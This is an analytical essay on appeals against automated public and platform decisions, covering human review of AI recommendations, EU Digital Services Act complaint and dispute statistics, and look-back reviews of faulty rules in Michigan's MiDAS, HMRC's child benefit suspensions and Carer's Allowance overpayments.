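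The safest arrangement lets the AI grant appeals but not reject them, so that a person reviews every appeal before it is rejected. This fits the legal right to human review, and people with clearly valid appeals quickly get the correct result. But it saves only a modest amount of staff time. If the AI correctly granted half of the 18,000 deserving appeals, the half-sized team would still have 51,000 left and under 24 minutes for each. The operator would also have to check a sample of the grants, because appellants would soon learn what kind of letter succeeds.

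The main objection is that the second system may make the same mistakes as the first. If both get a share *e* of cases wrong, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of the first system's errors that the second repeats = e + r × (1 − e)

If two systems each have an error rate of 5 per cent and their errors are unrelated, the second repeats 5 per cent of the first one's mistakes and catches the rest. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it repeats 62 per cent. The two systems are equally accurate in both scenarios, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to judge whether the second is a useful check.

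Lee and colleagues' two admissions models used the same method and overlapping training data, yet gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of applicants, mostly in the middle of the range. The correlation between the scores was 0.75. Nobody can calculate the correlation between the models' errors without knowing who should have been admitted, but the disagreements are still useful for choosing which cases a human should look at first.

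Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence. Neither had access to recommendation letters, so both would miss the same facts about an applicant. In the case of the bank's borrower, a second model that uses the same credit file will count the stranger's debts again, even if its design is different. It can catch the error only if it also has her evidence and the original loan documents.

A human who reviews the cases that the AI recommends rejecting may also defer too readily, because the original automated decision and the AI's recommendation both go against the appellant. A simple precaution is to hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a provisional decision.

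### Tests that expose a rubber stamp

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and the system has a stop button, or run a trial to see whether the overseers catch wrong outputs. The trial is more informative, but they warn that it needs expertise and money, and that its results may not carry over to another setting. The difficulty seems manageable for an appeals office, because the operator can build the trial into ordinary work.

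One way to test reviewers is to add files to their queue for which the right decision is already known. Each month the operator adds 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones, taken from closed cases with the identities changed. Using both kinds exposes reviewers who reverse every refusal as well as those who uphold every one. If a team of 25 catches 60 of the 100 errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Each reviewer sees only four of the errors a month, so judging individuals takes about a year. At 40 minutes a file, the test takes 1,600 hours a year, or one reviewer's time. The ICO's toolkit suggests something similar, called mystery shopping, which uses deliberately misleading information.

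Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child welfare hotline where the software sometimes accidentally displayed incorrect risk scores. Staff evidently considered more than the score, because they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

In a blind re-review, a second person decides the case without seeing the software's result or the first reviewer's ruling. Some disagreement is normal in difficult cases, so the operator needs a baseline from files that two people have read blind. Suppose those pairs disagree on 10 per cent of files, while blind and ordinary reviewers disagree on 25 per cent, mostly because the ordinary reviewers upheld more refusals. The extra 15 points are a fair estimate of how much the earlier decisions influence the ordinary reviewers. A panel should then examine some of the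 disputed files, since the blind reviewers may be wrong.

The easiest test is to compare individual reviewers' reversal rates, which the operator already has. It works only if the operator assigns cases at random, because a specialist in fraud appeals may be right to reverse fewer decisions. In the fully staffed office, each reviewer handles 2,400 appeals a year, and the average reversal rate is 24 per cent if only wronged people win. Chance alone would keep nearly all reviewers between 22 and 26 per cent. Someone at 3 per cent is probably not reading the files, and someone at 50 per cent may be reversing sound decisions. In its toolkit, the ICO tells operators to have a process for re-reviewing the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer, which would correct the past decisions as well as the reviewer's practice.

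A high rate of agreement with the software is harder to interpret. *Man and machine* reports that judges given the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial risk tool, followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. But in a randomised trial that Lee and colleagues cite, providing the tool had little overall effect on judges' decisions, so they would mostly have decided the same way without it. Similarly, if all 25 reviewers reverse 2 per cent of refusals, comparing their rates won't reveal a problem. The operator would need the seeded errors or the blind re-review to find out whether its software is very accurate or its reviewers have stopped checking.

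## Running appeals by the million and adding an outside body

The appeals office in the last example received 60,000 appeals a year. In the second half of 2025, the largest online platforms in the EU together decided about that many every six hours. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports to get 45.3 million decided complaints in six months. Users were challenging moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post or the closure of an account, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the platforms to consider their complaints.

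### The three steps of the Digital Services Act

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes the case of a photographer in Czechia. Facebook removed an artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. The DSA gives someone in this position three steps:

1. Under Article 17, the platform must send a statement of reasons. As Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, explain, it has to cover what the platform did, the facts and rule it relied on, any use of software to find the post or decide on it, and the ways to challenge the decision.
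2. Under Article 20, the user can complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must answer with reasons. Qualified staff have to supervise these decisions, and software may not make them alone.
3. Under Article 21, the user can go to a dispute body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and its decision does not bind the platform.

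The Act lets users go to a dispute body without first completing an internal complaint, and to a court at any stage (Council of the EU, 2022). Someone who reports a post has the same rights if the platform leaves it up, so the Act covers people attacked in posts as well as people whose posts are removed.

These rights apply whether or not a human took part in the original decision, which avoids the GDPR's difficulty with the word "solely". Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements of reasons that eight platforms issued over four months from September 2023, and found that software had enforced the vast majority of the decisions. The main weakness of the three steps is that they include no interim protection, so a seller's account can stay closed until the complaint and the dispute are both over.

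### What share of decisions people appeal

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not give the total number of decisions for the same period. A DSA factsheet in the files of the Folketing, the Danish parliament, puts it at between 17 million and more than 40 million a day, which allows a rough estimate of the share appealed:

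- with 40 million decisions a day: 165 million ÷ (730 × 40 million) = 0.6 per cent
- with 17 million decisions a day: 165 million ÷ (730 × 17 million) = 1.3 per cent

This assumes that the daily range held for the whole two years, that both counts cover the same platforms, and that each appeal concerned a different decision. None is likely to be exactly true. For example, Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints in the second half of 2025 without saying how it decided them, so Maynard's total of 45.3 million excludes them. Including them would raise the upper estimate for that half-year from 1.4 to 2 per cent. The share is still very small under any of these assumptions.

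The figure is less alarming than a similar one would be for benefits or health care, because much of what platforms remove is spam or fraud, and the people who posted it have no grounds for appeal. The reversal rate covers only decisions that users complained about, so it isn't a true error rate, though Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate". The rates also differ too much between companies to reflect a common standard. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent of the decisions that users complained about, TikTok 46.2 per cent and the online shop SHEIN 93.5 per cent.

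Having a person review every complaint would take a large staff. At five minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 3.8 million hours, or some 4,700 people working 800 hours each in the half-year. At 30 seconds each, about 470 people would be enough, but they would have little time to consider anything the user wrote.

HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) raises doubts about how much human review takes place. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people attacked online, found that TikTok answered 76 per cent of its complaints in 2024 after exactly 30 minutes. HateAid suspects that software made these decisions, which seems likely, although TikTok could have released human decisions in batches.

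After a warning, platforms can stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. It also reversed the smallest share of decisions among the large services that Maynard lists. YouTube may attract more mass filers, or count suspensions differently. But a platform that wrongly rejects complaints will also tend to see the people who keep complaining as abusive, so a regulator should check a random sample of these suspensions.

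### A test with posts that lawyers thought illegal

HateAid's test comes closer to measuring reach than the platforms' statistics do, because it began with posts that the platforms probably should have removed. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts and comments on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Qualified lawyers had checked each one and judged it very likely to be illegal, usually as incitement to hatred, a banned symbol, an insult or defamation.

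The platforms removed 44 per cent of the posts after a simple report in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. HateAid then filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to dispute bodies. The success rate for internal complaints fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025. After all three steps, the platforms had removed 57 per cent of the posts, so the two kinds of appeal together added only about ten percentage points.

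HateAid describes its results as unrepresentative, and a court might disagree with its lawyers about some of the insults. But an ordinary user would probably have done worse, because HateAid's staff knew the law, wrote out their reasons and kept going after a refusal. They could not even file an internal complaint about comments on YouTube, because YouTube offered no procedure for one.

### What the dispute bodies do

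There are nine certified dispute bodies in eight member states, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the best documented are Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, and User Rights, in Berlin. The Appeals Centre checks whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, while User Rights also considers whether a post is illegal.

Few people use the outside bodies. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million of the complaints in Maynard's total for the second half of 2025, and users submitted 14,989 outside disputes in the same period, about one for every 1,800 rejections. The Appeals Centre says platforms still do too little to tell users the bodies exist. Use is growing, though. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had started to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended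 accounts.

Whether a user gets a ruling can depend on which body they choose. Half of HateAid's 50 cases had no decision after 90 days. ADROIT, in Malta, decided none of its eleven cases, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of fourteen. User Rights ruled for HateAid in every case it closed and gave detailed reasons. RTR reports that a complicated process for connecting to the platforms hindered about 44 per cent of its admissible cases, so the bodies are not solely to blame for the delays.

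The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, taking an average of 65 days. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193 after looking at the content. The other 7,378 were default decisions, made for the user because the platform did not supply the material needed for a review.

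| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Reviewed by the end of March 2026 | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave a post up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

How likely a user is to get a review depends largely on who holds the evidence. If a post is still online, the Appeals Centre can follow the user's link and read it. If the post has been removed or an account closed, only the platform has the post or knows why it closed the account. People who lose an account, and perhaps their income with it, are therefore the least likely to get a review.

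### What a default decision is worth

The Appeals Centre gives a platform 30 days to send the content and may decide for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it. In disputes about accounts, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It reports that some platforms say they cannot find this post, even though the user has supplied every detail they asked for. Others send only the short biography on the user's profile, or argue that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside Article 21. The centre received content from Meta in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes.

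The request itself may be part of the problem, because most of the eligible accounts had been closed under the platforms' rules on accounts, not their rules on content. If software closes an account because its login pattern looks like a bot's, there may be no offending post to send. But the platform must have had some evidence for closing the account, and it could send that.

Default decisions make the overturn rate hard to interpret. The Appeals Centre decided against platforms in 59 per cent of cases excluding defaults and 88 per cent including them. Maynard reports that 85.5 per cent of outside disputes in the second half of 2025 went against the platforms. Defaults probably make up much of that figure, so it does not mean that independent reviewers found six out of seven decisions wrong. User Rights considered the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded proceedings,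 but the same caution applies. Where it needed the platform to send restricted content, it decided 66 per cent of cases on the basis of missing information.

A platform that cannot justify a suspension loses the dispute, but the result doesn't bind it. It can keep the account closed, so it has little reason to look for the evidence. If it owes €100 in fees either way and finding the evidence would take €50 of staff time, it saves €50 by not answering. An American credit bureau, by contrast, must delete a debt it cannot verify.

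Making default decisions binding would change that, but it would put some other users at risk. If the 35 per cent overturn rate applied to all 5,000 account disputes, 1,750 of the suspensions would be wrong and 3,250 right. The few reviewed cases may well not be typical, but some of the 3,250 rightly suspended users would certainly be scammers or people who harass others. A reasonable rule would require the platform to restore the account after 30 days unless it sends either its evidence or a specific reason why restoring the account would endanger someone. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now negotiating common standards for supplying content.

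### Winning a dispute and getting the result

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each decision, so its figures distinguish winning a case from getting the result. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90 per cent of cases, and Meta in around 13 per cent. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. The share of complainants who got what they asked for was 69 per cent at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta.

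If both measures cover the same cases, the difference between them shows what happened to everyone else. When a complainant loses, the platform has nothing to change, so the case counts as a success on the first measure but not on the second.

| Out of 100 complainants | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Got what they asked for | 69 | fewer than 7 |
| Lost | about 21 | about 6 |
| Won, but the platform did not act | about 10 | about 87 |

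On this estimate, nearly everyone who took Meta to User Rights won, but nearly all of them got nothing. Many of the wins were probably default decisions, and Meta could fairly say that a default doesn't prove it made a mistake. But that defence is weak when Meta defaulted because it failed to send the content.

It also doesn't cover cases that somebody did review. The Appeals Centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups about hate speech on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 68 per cent of them. The Centre knows of only a handful in which the platform carried out its ruling. Individual users sometimes do better. Meta, for example, restored the Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

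The best results come when the platform corrects its decision early. User Rights sends the complaint to the platform first, so the platform can correct its decision before anyone rules on it. Platforms did this in 35.8 per cent of completed cases overall, but the rate was more than half at one platform and around 2 per cent at another. Such a large difference suggests that early correction depends more on the platform's willingness than on the difficulty of the cases.

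Article 24 already requires platforms to publish the share of dispute body decisions they implement. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* describes a common reporting format that makes platforms easier to compare. However, the Appeals Centre still does not receive consistent information about what happened after its decisions. Platforms would find it harder to ignore a ruling if they had to report each outcome to the dispute body and the user.

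### Fees and the privacy objection

Platforms pay for the dispute bodies through fees, which must be reasonable and cannot exceed a body's costs. A platform that loses must also repay the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a position paper from a technology industry association, called for guidance on reasonable fees and safeguards against abuse.

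The industry's concern has some basis, because users choose the body and platforms pay it, so a body that often rules for users could attract more cases and more fees. The DSA limits this risk by capping fees at cost and forbidding any link between the members' pay and the outcome. A regulator could test for bias by sending the same files to several bodies and comparing their rulings. Charging users instead would be worse, since even a €20 fee would deter most people from disputing the removal of a single post.

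YouTube sent the Appeals Centre no content between November 2024 and August 2025, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). A YouTube spokesperson said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards necessary for sharing user data, and that YouTube had its own appeals system (The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*).

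Asking for safeguards was reasonable, because a removed video may show people who never agreed to a review, and a suspended account's file may contain private messages. But these risks were a reason to negotiate terms for sharing the data, which YouTube and the Appeals Centre later did. YouTube has since sent the centre its first pieces of content, but the centre's breakdown of reviewed removals up to March 2026 still lists no YouTube cases. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

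### An appeal form with no room for reasons

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding of a more basic fault in the internal complaint process on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). It said users could not challenge moderation decisions effectively because they could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. Meta denied breaking the law and said its changes to the appeals process met the DSA's requirements (The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*).

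Without an explanation from the user, a second reviewer sees the same post and the same rule as the first. The photographer, for example, could not have pointed out the blurring. Some mistakes are obvious on a second look, but many are clear only with context. A post that quotes a threat to condemn it may look like the threat itself.

Meta has agreed to change the form. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026 and that Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will be able to explain their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). People who report illegal content will reach the right form within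 two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The agreement ended this part of the investigation without a fine, so the preliminary finding never became a final ruling that Meta had broken the law.

The text box will help only if someone reads what users write. Meta could test whether it helps by giving it to a random half of users first and comparing how often each group's appeals succeed. The commitments The Brussels Times lists do not include sending content to dispute bodies or carrying out their decisions, so a user who loses an appeal at Meta will still face the problems described above.

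### The Oversight Board's binding rulings

Meta already submits to binding outside rulings in a small number of cases. It created the Oversight Board, an independent panel that has chosen cases from Facebook and Instagram since October 2020. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's decision on the post in question, but the Board's wider policy recommendations are not binding. Because the Board chooses only a few cases, an ordinary user has almost no chance of having theirs heard. Even if the Board issued 100 rulings a year, the Appeals Centre would make that many decisions in about four days.

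The Board's influence comes mainly from its recommendations. It has made more than 300, and Meta has implemented 75 per cent of them, according to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's own five-year report. In 2022 the Board ruled on an Iranian protest slogan, "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei"), and Instagram posts containing the slogan later increased by 29 per cent. A single case can therefore affect many people who never appealed. However, the count of implemented recommendations gives a minor change of wording the same weight as a major change of policy.

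The Board can make decisions that bind Meta, but it hears very few people. Thousands of people take their cases to the dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding. The Board planned to begin reviewing decisions about accounts in a 2026 pilot, which could settle some questions of principle, but it could not review thousands of suspended accounts individually.

### Can individual appeals govern a mass system?

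The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks lawmakers rely too heavily on appeals of every kind. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) considers the usual picture of moderation misleading and incomplete. In that picture, platforms write rules like a legislature and moderators apply them to one post after another like judges, so the natural way to hold a platform accountable is to give each user rights like those of a litigant in court.

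In her view, the decisions that matter most come before any individual case. A platform chooses how confident its software must be before it removes a post, which languages to train it on, and how many people to hire. These choices determine how many mistakes the platform makes and who suffers from them. She describes moderation as "a project of mass speech administration" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2022) and wants rules aimed at these earlier choices. According to the law review site Jotwell, she thinks regulators should learn from administrative law, which deals with how agencies organise their work, instead of from court procedure.

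The official counts support her on scale. Suppose that 5 per cent of moderation decisions are wrong (an invented figure). At 17 million decisions a day, platforms made about 620 million wrong decisions in two years, and the almost 50 million reversals corrected at most 8 per cent of them. Cutting the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent would have prevented 124 million mistakes without anyone having to complain, two and a half times as many as the appeals corrected.

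HateAid's test also suggests how much a change of policy can matter. Meta relaxed its rules on some political and religious content in January 2025. Facebook and Instagram then left up illegal posts similar to ones they had removed in 2024, and on Instagram the success rate of HateAid's complaints fell from 33 per cent to zero, although the right to complain had not changed. The numbers are small and the timing does not prove that the new rules were the cause, but the case fits Douek's argument well.

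Kate Klonick, another law professor, accepts that moderation is a system but thinks Douek attacks a caricature of earlier scholarship and never properly defines her alternative. In her reply, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she says systems thinking has to cover "both the ocean and the wave". Individual decisions are part of the system, so a theory that treats them as a distraction is incomplete.

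The DSA takes both approaches, since it also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Eder (2024) argues in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that these duties create a "virtuous loop" for dealing with the wider harms of moderation. Eder co-founded User Rights and so has an interest in the DSA's success, but there is already some evidence that disputes can contribute to such a loop. The Slovak association digiQ took posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other groups to the Appeals Centre, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 84 per cent of the cases it reviewed. Nearly all the posts were in Slovak, and either the platforms' filters had missed them or nobody had assessed them.

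DigiQ picked the posts, so the 84 per cent is not an error rate for Slovak, but it is still a useful warning. Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms do not have to record the language of the posts they moderate, so no one could have spotted this problem from the official database. The Appeals Centre passed examples from digiQ to the Commission for a report on systemic risks.

Douek's argument is a persuasive reason not to rely on appeals alone, but a much less persuasive reason to do without them. A seller whom a platform mistook for a fraudster needs someone to look at her case now, because better software next year will not reopen her account.

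## Finding and correcting everyone affected

When a reviewer reverses a decision because the rule behind it was wrong, the same rule has probably harmed other people who never appealed. An operator can find them through a look-back review, re-examining every past decision the fault may have affected. Australia's refunds after Robodebt were a late correction of this kind.

### The steps of a look-back review

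1. *Detect a shared fault.* Reviewers record the reason for every reversal, so that the operator notices when many of them involve the same rule or data source.
2. *Pause the rule.* The operator stops making new decisions under it and stops collecting money under old ones.
3. *List everyone it touched*, including people who paid without protest, moved away or died. This requires a log of which version of the rule decided each case. Colorado's benefits system could not produce such a list.
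4. *Decide again on sound data.* A second look at the same faulty records will give the same answer.
5. *Restore money and records*, including penalties and seized tax refunds.
6. *Tell other bodies* that received the wrong result, such as credit bureaus or other benefit offices.
7. *Publish the outcome:* how many decisions the operator reviewed and changed, how many people it could not find, and how long correction took.

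The second step is the hardest for an operator to take, because at that point the operator only suspects a problem. A numerical trigger set in advance makes this step easier.

### When appeals should stop a rule

Suppose 10 per cent of appeals normally succeed, and 36 of the last 200 appeals against one rule did. The expected number is 20, and the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the result, is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. The result is therefore

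(36 − 20) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations above expectation

Chance alone would produce 36 or more successes about once in 2,500 tests, so the operator should pause the rule and read the 36 files. An operator that tested 500 rules every month would get two or three false alarms a year, which is tolerable if each pause lasts a few days.

The trigger fails when few people appeal. With ten appeals, five would have to succeed to reach the same level. If the true success rate has risen to 18 per cent, as in the example, that happens only about 2 per cent of the time.

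A test that looks for unusually high reversal rates on appeal fails if the normal rate is already too high. In February 2016, a state auditor found that Michigan's fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A test that treated a 92 per cent reversal rate as normal would not have flagged the problem, so an operator also needs a fixed ceiling. In April 2016, the auditor reported that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time.

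The operator can deal with both problems by regularly auditing a random sample of 200 uncontested decisions under each important rule. This works because it can apply the same arithmetic to the errors it finds, without waiting for complaints.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, before it introduced the MiDAS software, according to the University of Michigan (2024). It used MiDAS to search both new claims and old ones, some dating from 2007. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system generated 62,784 fraud cases against 49,910 people (Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017)).

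Michigan's unemployment agency corrected its false fraud findings in stages. By the time it settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false and acknowledged a 93 per cent error rate among the software's findings that no human had reviewed (InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). After the settlement, the agency was willing to review more cases. On 11 August 2017 it announced that it had finished the review and was refunding more than $20.8 million (State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)). The announcement came nearly four years after the first accusations and two years after the last ones the agency reviewed.

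Sources differ on how many findings were false. Michigan Building Trades reports that the review reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. Huq gives that figure only for the 40,195 claims that the software tagged alone, and 44 per cent for claims where people worked with it. If the remaining 22,589 cases all had some human involvement, about 70 per cent of all the findings, or about 44,000, were false.

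A refund could not undo the consequences. One woman near Detroit had declared bankruptcy, and an electrician had learned shortly before Christmas that he supposedly owed $13,000 (Bridge Michigan). Claimants had filed a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. The state fought it until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in the summer of 2022 that they could be compensated (Michigan Public, 2022). That October, the attorney general agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). Final approval took another fifteen months (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*).

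The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. About 8,100 people were eligible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, compared with the roughly 40,000 whom the software had accused. The settlement averaged about $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees. The agency's own review therefore reached many more people than the settlement, but only the settlement paid for harm beyond the money taken.

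### Child benefit stopped on travel data

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began suspending child benefit for families who seemed to have emigrated. The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger records and told HMRC which of them appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC then stopped the payments and asked for proof of residence.

The records showed only intended journeys by air. People who cancelled a trip could therefore look like emigrants, as could those who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. One family didn't board their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate (The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*).

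HMRC had known the data were unreliable. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first removed anyone whose payroll records showed continuing work in Britain. According to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, HMRC dropped this check for the main rollout because it had only temporary staff, who found it too complicated. The travel search also grew from the previous 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Many families had to answer a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

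HMRC suspended 23,794 claims before it stopped opening new cases at the end of October. It then ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims, automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and let other families confirm their eligibility by phone. HMRC's chief executive wrote to MPs that, as of 27 July, about 14,400 families were eligible, 9,300 were ineligible and 100 cases were still open (Marks, 2026). About 60 per cent of the suspensions were therefore wrong. HMRC had settled 76 per cent of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, and it backdated their payments.

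HMRC corrected this quickly but could have stopped the suspensions sooner. Calls from claimants rose from 4 per cent of active cases in the week of 15 September to 13 per cent two weeks later. Stopping then would have prevented about 14,200 suspensions. The signal was ambiguous, however, because the call rate had reached 10 per cent in August on fewer than a hundred calls, and complaints did not rise.

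A sample of cases would have given clearer evidence. The payroll check removed 12.6 per cent of cases in the pilot and 22.4 per cent when HMRC brought it back. At those rates, 200 cases from early August would have included about 45 removals, compared with the 25 expected from the pilot, a difference of about four standard deviations. Some of the excess may be due to the simpler check, which was more generous to claimants. But HMRC had more than 200 cases within two weeks of starting, and checking them would have been a small job for a few experienced staff before the numbers grew.

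HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But the travel data still largely determined the result, because the remaining checks before an enquiry removed only 5 per cent of the Home Office's matches.

### Carer's Allowance and a decade of wrong guidance

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after a disabled person. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week, and a carer who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment. The law allows the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to average earnings that fluctuate, but its staff guidance misstated the rules between April 2015 and September 2025.

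A carer who earns £250 one week and £120 the next averages £185 a week, which is under the earnings limit. If her earnings aren't averaged, she is over the limit every other week, and after a year she owes 26 × £83.30, or about £2,166. DWP created false debts like hers by failing to average earnings when it should have, unlike Robodebt, which created them by averaging income that officials should have left alone.

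Automation played a limited part. Software compared benefit records with payroll data and sent DWP an alert when a carer's earnings changed (Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025)). Staff then worked out the earnings by hand, and DWP expects automating that step to take several years (*Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*). The fault was in the instructions given to people. Sayce also found that DWP had examined only about half of the alerts between 2019 and 2024, so a debt could keep growing after software had flagged it (*Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025)).

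DWP began reassessing cases on 13 April 2026. It expected to review more than 200,000 and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, with £75 million over three years, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). In *Unpaid carers deserve action, not just our thanks*, the Liberal Democrat MP Alison Bennett (2026) writes that DWP had cleared 2,400 cases by September and 230,900 were waiting, a backlog she calculates would last about 40 years at that pace. To meet its target of March 2029, DWP would have to clear about 7,700 cases a month, about sixteen times its rate so far.

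DWP also did not pause recovery. It sent 1,400 repayment demands in January 2026 for overpayments involving the averaging rules, according to Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*. A minister defended continued recovery as a balance between fairness to carers and the duty to taxpayers (Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026)). The Work and Pensions Committee's *Carers Allowance* (2026), a letter from the MPs who oversee the department, asked for the cost-benefit analysis behind the decision to continue.

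The minister has a point, since DWP expects most of the debts to stand. But delaying recovery of 1,400 debts for three years would cost about £166,000, assuming 4 per cent interest and £988 per debt, the average for a new overpayment in 2023–24. Even if some carers never repay, the cost would be small compared with the £75 million budget.

### Who forced the reviews

| | MiDAS | Child benefit | Carer's Allowance |
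|---|---|---|---|
| Period of faulty decisions | October 2013 to August 2015 | August to October 2025 | April 2015 to September 2025 |
| Cases to review | 62,784 | 23,794 | About 233,000 |
| Wrong decisions | Perhaps 44,000 | About 14,400 | About 25,000 carers expected to gain |
| Time from first faulty decisions to correction | Nearly four years | Under four months for three-quarters of eligible families | Eleven years before the review began |
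| Main pressure | State auditor, federal lawsuit | Claimants' calls, press, MPs | Carers, press, whistleblowers, independent review |

None of these reviews began with a routine check by the operator. HMRC came closest, because it was tracking calls and saw them rise in October, but by then journalists were also involved. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes how that outlet and the Guardian exposed the suspensions, after which MPs from several parties demanded answers.

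A parliamentary committee had already recommended reforms to Carer's Allowance in 2019. Sayce credits MPs, journalists and carers who spoke out with bringing the problem to public attention, and the Centre for Care's *Carer's Allowance overpayments inquiry* (2025) singles out the Guardian's reporting. Press attention can bring a review forward by years, but only if victims have a story that a newspaper wants to print. In Michigan, the auditor documented the false findings a year before the federal settlement widened the review, which suggests that someone must have the power to enforce an auditor's report.

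Pressure explains only part of the difference in speed. HMRC was dealing with recent suspensions and could check them against payroll data, while DWP has to recalculate up to ten years of weekly earnings.

### What automatic correction costs

The quickest correction is to reverse every decision under the faulty rule without looking at individual cases. This inevitably benefits some people whom the operator had treated correctly. If *w* is the share of decisions that were wrong, *D* the average amount at stake and *c* the cost of reviewing a case, blanket reversal is cheaper for the operator when

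(1 − w) × D < c

In Michigan, about 93% of the findings that no human had checked were wrong (*w* ≈ 0.93). Reversing a $1,000 penalty in every such case would have given away an average of $70 per case, probably less than the cost of a careful review. For Carer's Allowance, *w* is about 0.11, so cancelling an average debt of £988 would give away about £880. If the £75 million covers only the cost of the work, a review costs about £320, which is less than that, and DWP is right to look at cases individually. It could still save money by cancelling debts below about £360 without a review, provided that small debts are wrong as often as large ones. The formula leaves out the years people spend waiting, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

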